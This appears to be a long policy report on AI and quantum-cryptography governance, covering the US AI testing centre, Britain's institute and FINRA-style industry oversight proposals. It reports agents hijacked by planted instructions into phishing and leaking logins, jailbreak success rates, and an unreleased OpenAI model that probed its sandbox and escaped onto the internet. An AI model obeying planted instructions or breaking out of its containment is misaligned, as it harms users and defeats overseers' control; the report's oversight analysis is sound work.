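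The separate discoveries behind the government's warning on 2 December are harder to assess because officials have not said which methods they affect. In a joint statement, three US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

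Secrecy may well be right, since publishing an attack on a method in use would help criminals before users could switch. But it removes the open scrutiny that made NIST's competition trustworthy, and the NSA is an awkward judge because it breaks other people's codes as well as protecting American ones. The review group can examine only what companies choose to share. It has asked AI companies to report which systems their models attacked, which withstood the attacks, and how much effort they spent on each. Knowing the effort would be useful even when an attack failed, because a failure after only an hour is little evidence that a system is secure.

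A body covering several technologies might help to arrange for AI companies to report serious cryptographic findings. It would need cryptographers and a right to information from the companies, but no knowledge of geoengineering or how to build a quantum computer. The simpler reform would be to require AI companies by law to report these findings in confidence, and to have an independent panel check how the government handles them.

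### Export controls

Governments restrict quantum hardware directly through export controls. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export some quantum computers, depending on their number of qubits and error rate. A machine with 34 to 99 working qubits is covered only if it makes at most one error in 10,000 two-qubit operations. Larger machines are covered at higher error rates, and those with 2,000 or more qubits are covered whatever their error rate. The rule also covers some specialised refrigerators, components and software. Britain, Canada, Japan and several EU countries adopted similar controls.

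These controls can slow down a rival that needs foreign parts, but they do not restrict what a company builds or runs at home. They also do not prevent new research from reducing the number of qubits needed, which has recently fallen much faster than anyone could build machines. Under a companion to the June order, the United States is also expanding an FBI team that protects quantum research from foreign espionage, according to Quantum Computing Report (2026).

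### Britain's advice and an "atomic agency"

Britain's Regulatory Horizons Council, which advises ministers on regulatory reform, considered a broader set of quantum products in a February 2024 report and recommended against a single set of rules for all of them. A brain scanner that uses quantum sensors raises questions for a medical regulator, while a quantum navigation device raises them for transport authorities. The Council preferred to start with technical standards, guidance and test facilities, and to add binding rules where a particular use needed them. The government broadly accepted this in October 2024 and agreed that it was too early for quantum-specific legislation.

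The legal scholar Mauritz Kop takes the opposite view. In May 2025 he proposed an international "atomic agency" for quantum technology and AI, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He worries about an arms race between the great powers and wants shared standards and research, as well as safeguards against the spread of the most dangerous uses. National rules alone cannot do this, because a code-breaking quantum computer in one country exposes messages in all the others.

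Unlike its nuclear counterpart, a quantum agency would have very little to inspect. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how far a plant has enriched it. Quantum code-breaking has no equivalent material, and the rival designs use superconducting circuits, atoms or trapped ions, so a limit on one component would not restrict designs that don't use it. An agreed limit of 100,000 qubits would be too low for some designs and ten times too high for the Caltech one. The governments most likely to build a code-breaking machine would also want it for spying, and would be unlikely to let inspectors see it. Kop's agency might be worth planning before anyone has such a machine, but the case for setting it up now is weak.

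### What a regulator could test or license today

A quantum regulator could measure how many logical qubits a machine has and how often they fail. These figures would help governments forecast when a machine will be able to break the encryption now in use, and requiring developers to report them above some threshold would cost little. Requiring a licence to operate would help less, because no known machine can break that encryption, so the regulator would have no dangerous machine to refuse, and a secret military project would not apply for a licence.

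Testing encryption products would be more useful, but NIST already runs a programme in which accredited laboratories check that products implement its standards correctly. The June order directs NIST to speed up this programme. Giving it more staff would probably achieve more than creating a second testing body.

A bank supervisor or an energy regulator could require private companies that have no deadline to complete an inventory within a year and switch their most sensitive systems by 2030. These regulators already know which companies they oversee and can often penalise them, so they could start sooner than a new agency. A new agency would first need a statute, a budget and cryptographers, whom technology companies also want to hire.

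## The US government's centre for testing AI models

NIST, which ran the encryption competition, also houses the US government's main unit for testing AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI can examine a model before its release and exchange findings with the intelligence agencies, which Frazier's nonprofit could not count on being able to do. But it is not a regulator. Companies decide whether to hand over their models, and other officials decide what to do about the results.

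### Three names and $10 million

The Commerce Department set up the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Congress passed no law to create it, so it relied on NIST's general authority to do research and help write standards. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test new models before and after release.

Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, changed the centre's name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. MeriTalk quotes his complaint about "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", but FedScoop found that the centre's main role had hardly changed. The present name follows a September 2026 order for agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

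According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American models with foreign ones, looks for hidden back doors in the models of "adversaries", and guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. This last task could conflict with its safety testing, because a foreign regulator could cite any serious fault the centre found in an American model as a reason to regulate it.

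The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. OpenAI said it had used 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to attack its own GPT-5.6 models before releasing them. At an illustrative $2 an hour, testing a single release this way would cost $1.4 million, or 14% of the centre's yearly budget. The centre's workload is also growing. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

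### Testing DeepSeek

In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. It compared them with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

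The differences in security were much larger. In one test the models acted as agents carrying out tasks for a user, and the testers planted instructions meant to divert them. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow the planted instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away the user's login details, all in a simulation. In another test the centre made openly malicious requests using a common "jailbreak", a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

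The jailbreak result may exaggerate the gap. American companies had probably trained their models to resist that jailbreak, which was already common, and a newer one might have worked on them more often. The hijacking result is more useful to customers, because a business that lets an agent read its email would be the first to suffer if the agent were hijacked.

Because DeepSeek's models are free to download, the centre could test them without the company's consent, just as IIHS can buy a car without the carmaker's. NIST's page also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. By then, officials had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its reviews. Either the ban had exceptions or somebody relaxed it, and the administration could easily make an exception for a report on a Chinese competitor.

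### Anthropic's models go offline

In April, the administration hired Colin Burns as the centre's director and removed him within days. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the reason was his past work for Anthropic. The company was already in a dispute with the government, which had labelled it a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Chris Fall took over as director.

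On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI security. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, it gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to design a classified set of tests for cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". They had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework for companies to show such models to the government before release. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that the order did not give CAISSI the central role.

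A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account, in which some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally.

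Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, which only trusted organisations could use, but it had safeguards that blocked help with hacking, among other things. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

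Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak that got Fable to look for security holes in software. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak essentially amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The centre had the skills to settle this argument, but outsiders had no report from it to read.

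The export controls that Commerce used were also poorly suited to the problem, because they are meant to keep technology away from foreigners. If the danger was that criminals would use Fable to break into computers, the order did not target American criminals. They lost access only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. A company that checked passports could have kept selling to every American.

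Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day with a new system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic expected this system to flag harmless coding requests more often too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that, according to Anthropic, researchers from the centre had tested the new safeguards and described them as "extraordinarily strong". That may well be true, but the public heard this assessment from the company being tested, without the method or results.

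### OpenAI's staggered release

By then the government had also intervened with OpenAI. The company announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June but, at the administration's request, first offered it only to customers the government had cleared. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared customers' names with officials, who gave feedback. In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version, Sol, could discover the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but could not produce a working one.

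The Commerce Department approved a wider release after more government testing, and the models became generally available on 9 July, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but objected to the process becoming "the long-term default". It had an obvious reason to agree, since Anthropic's best models were offline when the government made its request.

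Critics complained that the administration was making up the rules as it went along. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said it had no consistent rules or firm limits on the state's power. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" but welcomed the end of the controls on Anthropic. The two companies wanted a repeatable process. Anthropic went further and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute made the process transparent and fair.

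In the administration's defence, its framework did not exist yet and the models' cyber abilities were new. Fable was offline for less than three weeks and GPT-5.6 was restricted for about two, which is a small loss if either model was dangerous. These were arguably the kind of early controls that Parson recommends, but outsiders did not know what evidence had led officials to impose or lift them.

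The deals also had effects beyond those few weeks. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter from Lutnick that reportedly said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The letter bound only Anthropic, which had agreed to the terms while its newest products were off the market, whereas a regulator might impose the same duties on every company after publishing a draft and inviting comments.

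### A framework finished and withheld

Fall resigned in July after about three months as director. He gave no reason, but Kahn writes that the centre was thought to have lost influence in a struggle over which agencies should lead on AI. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. The administration was reportedly considering an industry-funded standards body, which might take over some of the centre's work.

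The White House said it had finished its framework for evaluating AI models by the deadline of 1 August. Three days later, staff discussed it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The White House did not plan to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) says the framework was expected to cover government access to models for up to 30 days before release, and rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property. It was unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access, and America's allies did not know whether they would be included.

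In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the briefings. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and promptly received 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost everything of interest was blacked out, apart from the names of two officials involved.

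There are good reasons to keep part of such a framework secret. A detailed test of whether a model can attack a power grid would also show people how to attack one, and some of the knowledge behind it may come from spies. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to handle those and little else. Carmakers did something similar when they strengthened the driver's side for a published crash test and left the passenger's side weaker. Companies may also share more about an unreleased model if they trust officials to keep the details from competitors.

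These reasons for secrecy apply to test questions and some results, but the White House is also withholding the procedure. An attacker would learn very little from the number of days officials have to reach a decision, or from the steps for contesting one. Publishing the exact threshold for a "covered" model is harder to justify, because it could reveal which abilities worry the government, but a developer needs to know roughly where it lies before spending heavily on training. The government could publish the procedure and an approximate threshold while keeping the test questions secret.

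Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer on the Protect Democracy case, called the secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". Nobody has shown that the government used the framework to reward or punish a company. But if it did, a small developer would struggle to prove it, because the developer could not compare its treatment with the rules. In a post that Forlini quotes, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that rules for such an important technology should be neither secret nor voluntary. The AI Now Institute adds that the leaked parts of the framework do not seem to address many core concerns about AI safety.

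### Closer to the White House

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the Wall Street Journal, Cairncross was one of the officials who had told the centre to stop publishing.

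On 8 November the Associated Press published a similar account from two former officials, who said staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director. Congress had been asking since August why the centre's reports had stopped. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, and the administration had not said how it would check whether companies were keeping the voluntary safety pact they had made in September.

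Critics told the AP that political officials might now alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others thought the centre would gain prominence and perhaps money. More prominence would help, because in June the order had given the central role to other agencies, and good test results are of little use if decision-makers never see them. But an informal reporting line seems a poor way to achieve this, because it gives White House officials influence over the work without making anyone publicly responsible for how they use that influence. The centre could brief the White House just as quickly if its staff still answered to NIST and had a duty to publish.

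### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain opened a similar body, also called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It too tests models but cannot block them, and it depends on companies for access before release. According to the AP, its budget is about eight times the American centre's, or roughly $80 million a year. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff.

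Companies do cooperate with the British institute. Anthropic said the institute, the US government and several private organisations were among the outside groups that spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable's safeguards before launch. Britain has a much smaller market than America, and its institute can't rely on export controls to put pressure on companies, so it probably gains access more through its expertise and reputation for discretion than through the threat of compulsion.

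The British institute has also published much more. In November 2024 it and its American counterpart released an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The release shows that a government tester can publish findings on an American model without losing the company's cooperation. In December 2025 the British institute published a report based on tests of more than 30 models over two years. In every system they tried, its testers found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request. Publishing results for many models together protects companies' secrets and still informs the public, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between two products.

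The American centre's silence seems to come mainly from political choices, since its British counterpart also sits inside a government department. But no law guarantees the British institute's independence either. A minister could cut its budget or change its priorities, much as Lutnick changed the American centre's name and emphasis.

### Depending on companies and on the government

A government tester has two advantages over a private one. It can use classified information about what hostile states are attempting, and it doesn't have to ask the industry for money. The second advantage could weaken if the government acquired a stake in the industry. The Center for AI Safety noted reports in early July that OpenAI was considering giving the government 5% of the company. That stake would be worth at least $50 billion at the valuation of $1 trillion or more that OpenAI was said to want, or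 5,000 times CAISI's annual budget. The government would then have a large financial interest in favourable test results.

The centre needs developers' consent to test unreleased models, which gives it a reason to be tactful. If it published a harsh report on one, the developer might refuse to hand over the next. It has more freedom with downloadable models, as its work on DeepSeek shows, and with models already on sale, because it can buy access to them. Testing models after release is too late to prevent harm in the first weeks, but the centre could publish findings on the main American models now in use without new legal powers, if the administration let it.

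For unreleased models, the government can pressure companies in other ways. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which also imposes export controls, so after June a company that refused a test had to consider what else the department might do. This pressure probably improves the centre's access to models, but it also gives officials power over releases without the published criteria or right of appeal that a licensing law would normally include. Several bills in Congress would give such testing a legal basis.

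Congress could also protect the centre's independence by law. It could give the director a fixed term, require a public summary of every completed evaluation within a set period, such as 60 days, and allow officials to withhold details only for stated security reasons. These protections would not require giving the centre the power to block a model. An order to stop publishing the summaries would break the law, but a president could still appoint a weak director, and Congress could still cut the centre's budget, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

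## An industry-funded standards body for AI modelled on FINRA

The government's testing centre has a small budget, and political officials have been able to stop it publishing. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a private testing body that AI companies would fund and the federal government would oversee. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American securities brokers. Unlike Frazier's nonprofit, FINRA can fine a firm or expel it from the business. It has these powers because Congress passed laws granting them, and Congress has passed no such law for AI.

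### How FINRA works

FINRA (2026) told Congress in April that it helps the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, oversee brokers. FINRA is a private not-for-profit organisation, but federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to be a member. By FINRA's count, it oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 people who work for them. The firms fund it through fees based on factors such as their income and staff size, so it doesn't have to ask Congress for a budget each year.

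Suppose a broker sells risky bonds to a retired customer who needs a safe income. FINRA's examiners may find the sale when they inspect the firm's records, or the customer may complain. FINRA's lawyers can then bring a case before a FINRA hearing panel, which can fine the firm, suspend the broker or expel either. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA also drafts its own rules, but most of them need the SEC's approval.

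FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by requiring public members to outnumber industry members on its board. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that this is enough. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, they describe "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities move away from the public's.

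According to the Cato Institute (2026), the SEC has also gradually tightened its control, setting more of the rules and reviewing more of the decisions. "Self-regulation" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what FINRA does today. The Institute considers some of the SEC's added control justified, because bodies like FINRA can punish firms and shut them out of a market.

### Hassabis's proposal

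Hassabis took up the idea a few months after it was first proposed. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, says that he proposed it in April and that Google adopted the structure in June. Thomas's version stays close to FINRA. Membership would be compulsory, the body's rules would have the force of law, and a government agency could veto its actions. An article in Lawfare argues for such bodies, starting from a collective action problem. A company that delays a product for safety tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so each company has a reason to test less than it would if everyone had to wait.

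Hassabis is more cautious about compulsion in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July. Industry would provide most of the money, and he says the body would need a lot of it to pay for excellent staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he went further, saying that independent members should be a majority.

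The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. A model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not its developer let people download it. Models below the thresholds, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt.

Thresholds that rise with the state of the art spare small developers, but a model that would need a review in 2026 could be exempt in 2028 while being just as useful to a hacker. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models that no government controls could have today's cyber abilities and much more serious ones. The body would therefore need some fixed thresholds for dangerous abilities as well as moving ones for general performance.

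At first, companies would voluntarily share frontier models for review "up to 30 days before release". Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that shared its model five days before launch would still be taking part. The testers would look for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. In models that act as agents, they would also look for deception and attempts to get round safeguards. Hassabis also wants them to check a few good practices, such as whether a model writes out its reasoning in a form people can read.

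The tests would change often, perhaps every three months at first. The companies would help develop them, but Hassabis thinks the body should eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with national security tests.

A review before release can miss harm that happens while a model is still inside the company. Kahn describes an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing in a closed environment, with instructions that included posting a result on GitHub, a public code-sharing website. The model spent an hour looking for weaknesses in the barrier that kept it off the internet, got through and posted the result. OpenAI paused the model and built new safeguards. Under Hassabis's plan, the standards body might not yet have known about the model, because its review would begin only when a release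 was near.

Hassabis thinks that once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", the government could quickly make passing it a condition of release in the United States. He adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. This would be more delicate than testing because competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. The companies would probably need government supervision or an exemption to do it safely.

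### The Treasury's plan and the stalled order

Hassabis had briefed the administration before he published, and told Axios that he wanted the new body working by the end of the year. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's story, says the new body would report to the SEC. Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks would set safety standards with AI companies, which were frustrated by the government's improvised interventions in June. The story does not specify which tests the body would run, who would fund it or what the SEC would do.

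Most of the industry's leaders were friendly to Hassabis's proposal. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes anything like licensing, told people it had merit and was better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly.

The administration then drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make the most advanced models. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the draft had circulated internally but had stalled. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, may have been one obstacle. According to The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*, a senior White House official said Zuckerberg had opposed the plan in a call with Trump.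 Another person said Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to change his position, but told him that anyone appointed to the body should share the president's light-touch approach.

Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies decided to go ahead with a standards body without the government after the draft order failed to win enough support within the administration. The body's standards would cover pre-release tests, safety incident reporting and the certification of outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and no launch had been reported by early December.

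At the end of September, the leading companies also signed a voluntary accord with Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord as saying that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law "over time".

The companies' planned authority would be funded by industry, as FINRA is, but would have no supervisor like the SEC. That is a large change, because the SEC can reject a FINRA rule that favours brokers too much, and nobody outside the industry could do the same for AI. The plan also does not yet specify how the authority would enforce its standards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel"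 under the guise of safety. Gomez and the companies he criticises all have a commercial interest here, but his complaint is harder to answer when three of the largest firms write the standards by themselves than when an agency has to approve them.

### A stock exchange's filing

A small American exchange has proposed a narrower use of the SEC's powers. On 1 December, Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) announced proposals for annual independent examinations of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reports. An exchange is itself a self-regulatory organisation and needs the SEC's approval for its rules on listed companies.

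This proposal has a firmer legal footing than Bessent's plan, because investors have an obvious interest in whether a company is exposed to an AI disaster. But its reach is limited, since an exchange's listing rules bind only the companies that list there, and a company that disliked its rules could choose the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq instead. The rules would matter much more if the big exchanges copied them. Even then, examining a company's safety policies may reveal little about what its next model can do.

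### FINRA's record with its own members

Critics of FINRA most often say it is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring these firms over investors. Whistleblowers say it has done little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase.

The most specific evidence comes from FINRA's power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" to warn investors. In the first year it had this power, FINRA labelled no firms. SLCG Economic Consulting looked at public records of customer complaints, regulatory trouble and links to brokers from expelled firms, and identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

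SLCG advises law firms that work on securities disputes, so it isn't neutral. FINRA also gives a firm one chance to avoid the label by cutting staff, and some of the 13 may have done so. But even if SLCG had been wrong about ten of the 13, FINRA would still have missed three. FINRA also had unusually good information, because customers who lose money complain and FINRA keeps the records, whereas an AI tester would have to judge models that nobody has used yet.

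Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said its fines are so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules. For example, a hypothetical firm that saves $20 million a year by not complying and pays a $5 million fine every second year is $17.5 million a year better off on average. An AI body could avoid this problem if it had the power to delay releases, because a month's delay would probably cost a large developer far more than any fine FINRA imposes.

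FINRA has recently been loosening its oversight. FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* reports that it is moving some firms from an examination every four years to one every six, and now tells firms in advance when examiners will come. It also brought in two outsiders with industry ties to review its enforcement. Its chief executive, Robert Cook, says he cares about the "right outcome" rather than the number of cases or the size of fines. He has a point, since those figures don't measure whether investors are safer. Still, the timing suggests that an industry-funded body is no better protected from a deregulatory mood in Washington than an agency is.

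An AI body would be more vulnerable than FINRA to pressure from large members. FINRA has thousands of members, and its critics mostly accuse it of going easy on the large ones, but nearly all of an AI body's members would be large. If six companies shared the costs equally, each would supply about 17% of the budget, and if one left in protest over a harsh report, the body would have to lay off staff. Compulsory fees would remove that threat, but the current voluntary versions do not have them.

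### The comparison with credit ratings

Nguyen and colleagues think the closest parallel to AI companies funding their own evaluators is the credit-rating industry. Agencies such as Moody's judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many securities built from risky mortgages. When the mortgages failed, the public lost much of its trust in the ratings.

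Part of the trouble was that a bank could take its business to another rating agency. Suppose each of three agencies has a 20% chance of rating a bad security too highly, and their mistakes are independent. A bank that must use one particular agency would get an inflated rating 20% of the time, but a bank that can ask all three and publish the highest rating would get one 49% of the time, even if every agency is honest. Agencies that want to keep their customers also have a reason to become more lenient.

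A single compulsory body would not have this problem, because a developer with a bad result could not turn to another evaluator. The comparison therefore counts more against a market of competing private evaluators than against a true copy of FINRA, but it still applies in part. The body's managers would know that AI companies paid their salaries, and some of its testers would hope to work for those companies later. Insurers that fund crash tests gain when the tests expose a weak car, whereas an AI developer has little to gain from a bad result on its own model.

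Supporters reply that the alternatives have worse problems. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rulemaking. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. That is a serious argument now that the government's testing centre has stopped publishing. It supports a body with its own income but does not settle whether the companies should provide that income directly. A levy fixed in advance by statute would also be safe from the yearly budget, and the companies could not bargain over it.

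Industry funding would also allow a larger budget. A 0.1% levy on combined company revenue of, say, $200 billion would raise $200 million a year, 20 times the budget of the government's centre. It would be hard to get that much from a foundation, and Congress has shown little interest in providing it.

### From voluntary to compulsory

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the safety nonprofit LawZero, objects mainly to making the standards voluntary at first. Kahn quotes him as saying that he understood the pragmatic reasons for this but that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. He also wants independent auditors to check whether companies have met the standards.

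Hassabis does promise that testing would become compulsory, so the disagreement is about how firm the promise is. His essay sets no date and does not say who would decide, or on what evidence, that the tests had become "effective and robust". A company that opposed compulsory testing could say each year that the science was not ready, and it would often be right, because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how dangerous a model is.

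The best argument for starting voluntarily is that a bad test should not have the force of law. If the body's first biology test failed harmless models or passed dangerous ones, the body could fix it much more easily before a statute relied on it. Hassabis could keep this advantage and still meet most of Bengio's objection by asking Congress to set a date now, perhaps two years away, when review would become compulsory unless Congress voted to postpone it. The companies would then have a reason to improve the tests rather than find fault with them.

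A mandatory scheme would also cover companies that would not join a voluntary one. A voluntary scheme works best on developers that already take safety seriously, and those are probably not the ones that most need checking. A requirement tied to the American market would reach foreign companies that want American customers, but it would do little about a model that anyone can download from a server abroad. Kahn points out that it would not cover a model that a government built for its own military.

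### Limits on handing power to a private body

Securities law requires the SEC to supervise FINRA. That law covers brokers, exchanges and investors, and gives the SEC no authority to decide whether an AI model is too good at writing malware. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so the SEC now polices what the company tells its shareholders, but that authority does not extend to approving its products. A president could use an executive order to invite companies to join a standards body, and could perhaps make membership a condition of some government contracts, but compulsory membership and fines for the whole industry would need an act of Congress.

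Congress could create such a body by law. It has used the model outside finance. Under a 2005 law, for example, a private organisation writes and enforces reliability standards for the power grid, and a federal energy regulator supervises it. But courts limit how much power Congress can give private bodies, and they have applied those limits to FINRA.

In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that FINRA could not expel Alpine, a broker, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. FINRA had begun a fast-track case to expel Alpine, which it accused of violating an earlier order. Expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC's review and would probably have put Alpine out of business, so a later successful appeal would have been little use. The court held that Alpine was likely to succeed in its claim that a private body may not expel a member without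 a government agency first having the chance to review the decision. It let FINRA's case against Alpine continue and did not strike FINRA down.

The same reasoning could easily apply to AI. If a private body blocked a model for three months, the developer might lose most of the model's useful life, since rivals would release better ones in the meantime. To be safe, Congress would probably have to let a federal agency review a block before it took effect. The agency would then quickly need experts who could tell whether the private testers were right. This makes the FINRA model less appealing, because it is supposed to spare the government from hiring such people. Testing and publishing raise much less difficulty, because they do not force anyone to do anything.

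Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, goes much further and argues that FINRA is unconstitutional altogether. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free markets. He argues that the Constitution sets out how officials who exercise the president's power must be appointed, in many cases with the Senate's consent, and that FINRA's staff write rules and enforce federal law without having been appointed this way. The foundation has made the same argument to a court in another case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*. The court in Alpine's case did not go nearly so far, and decades of practice support FINRA's position. Even so, it would be unwise to make an AI body's power to stop a dangerous model depend on a structure that opponents are already challenging in court.

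### Splitting the body into three

Nguyen used to be the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so two of the Council on Foreign Relations authors know the government's side of this work well. They accept that a body like FINRA could be reasonable, but want to divide its work among separate organisations with separate money:

- **Standards.** Someone has to define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies would go into this at all.
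- **Test infrastructure.** The companies would pay for shared software and equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that makes benchmarks. Different evaluators could then compare their results.
- **Evaluation.** Public-interest institutions would test the models. The authors suggest pairing RAND, which has long experience of classified research, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

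This answers much of the worry about capture, because a company could pay for the measuring equipment without influencing what counts as a pass, and it could not move its business to a more lenient standard-setter. Under the proposal, companies would also commit for several years to fund the system and to open their models to it, including ones they use only internally, so that none could quietly withdraw after a bad result. With such access, evaluators might have learned about OpenAI's escaping model while the company was still testing it.

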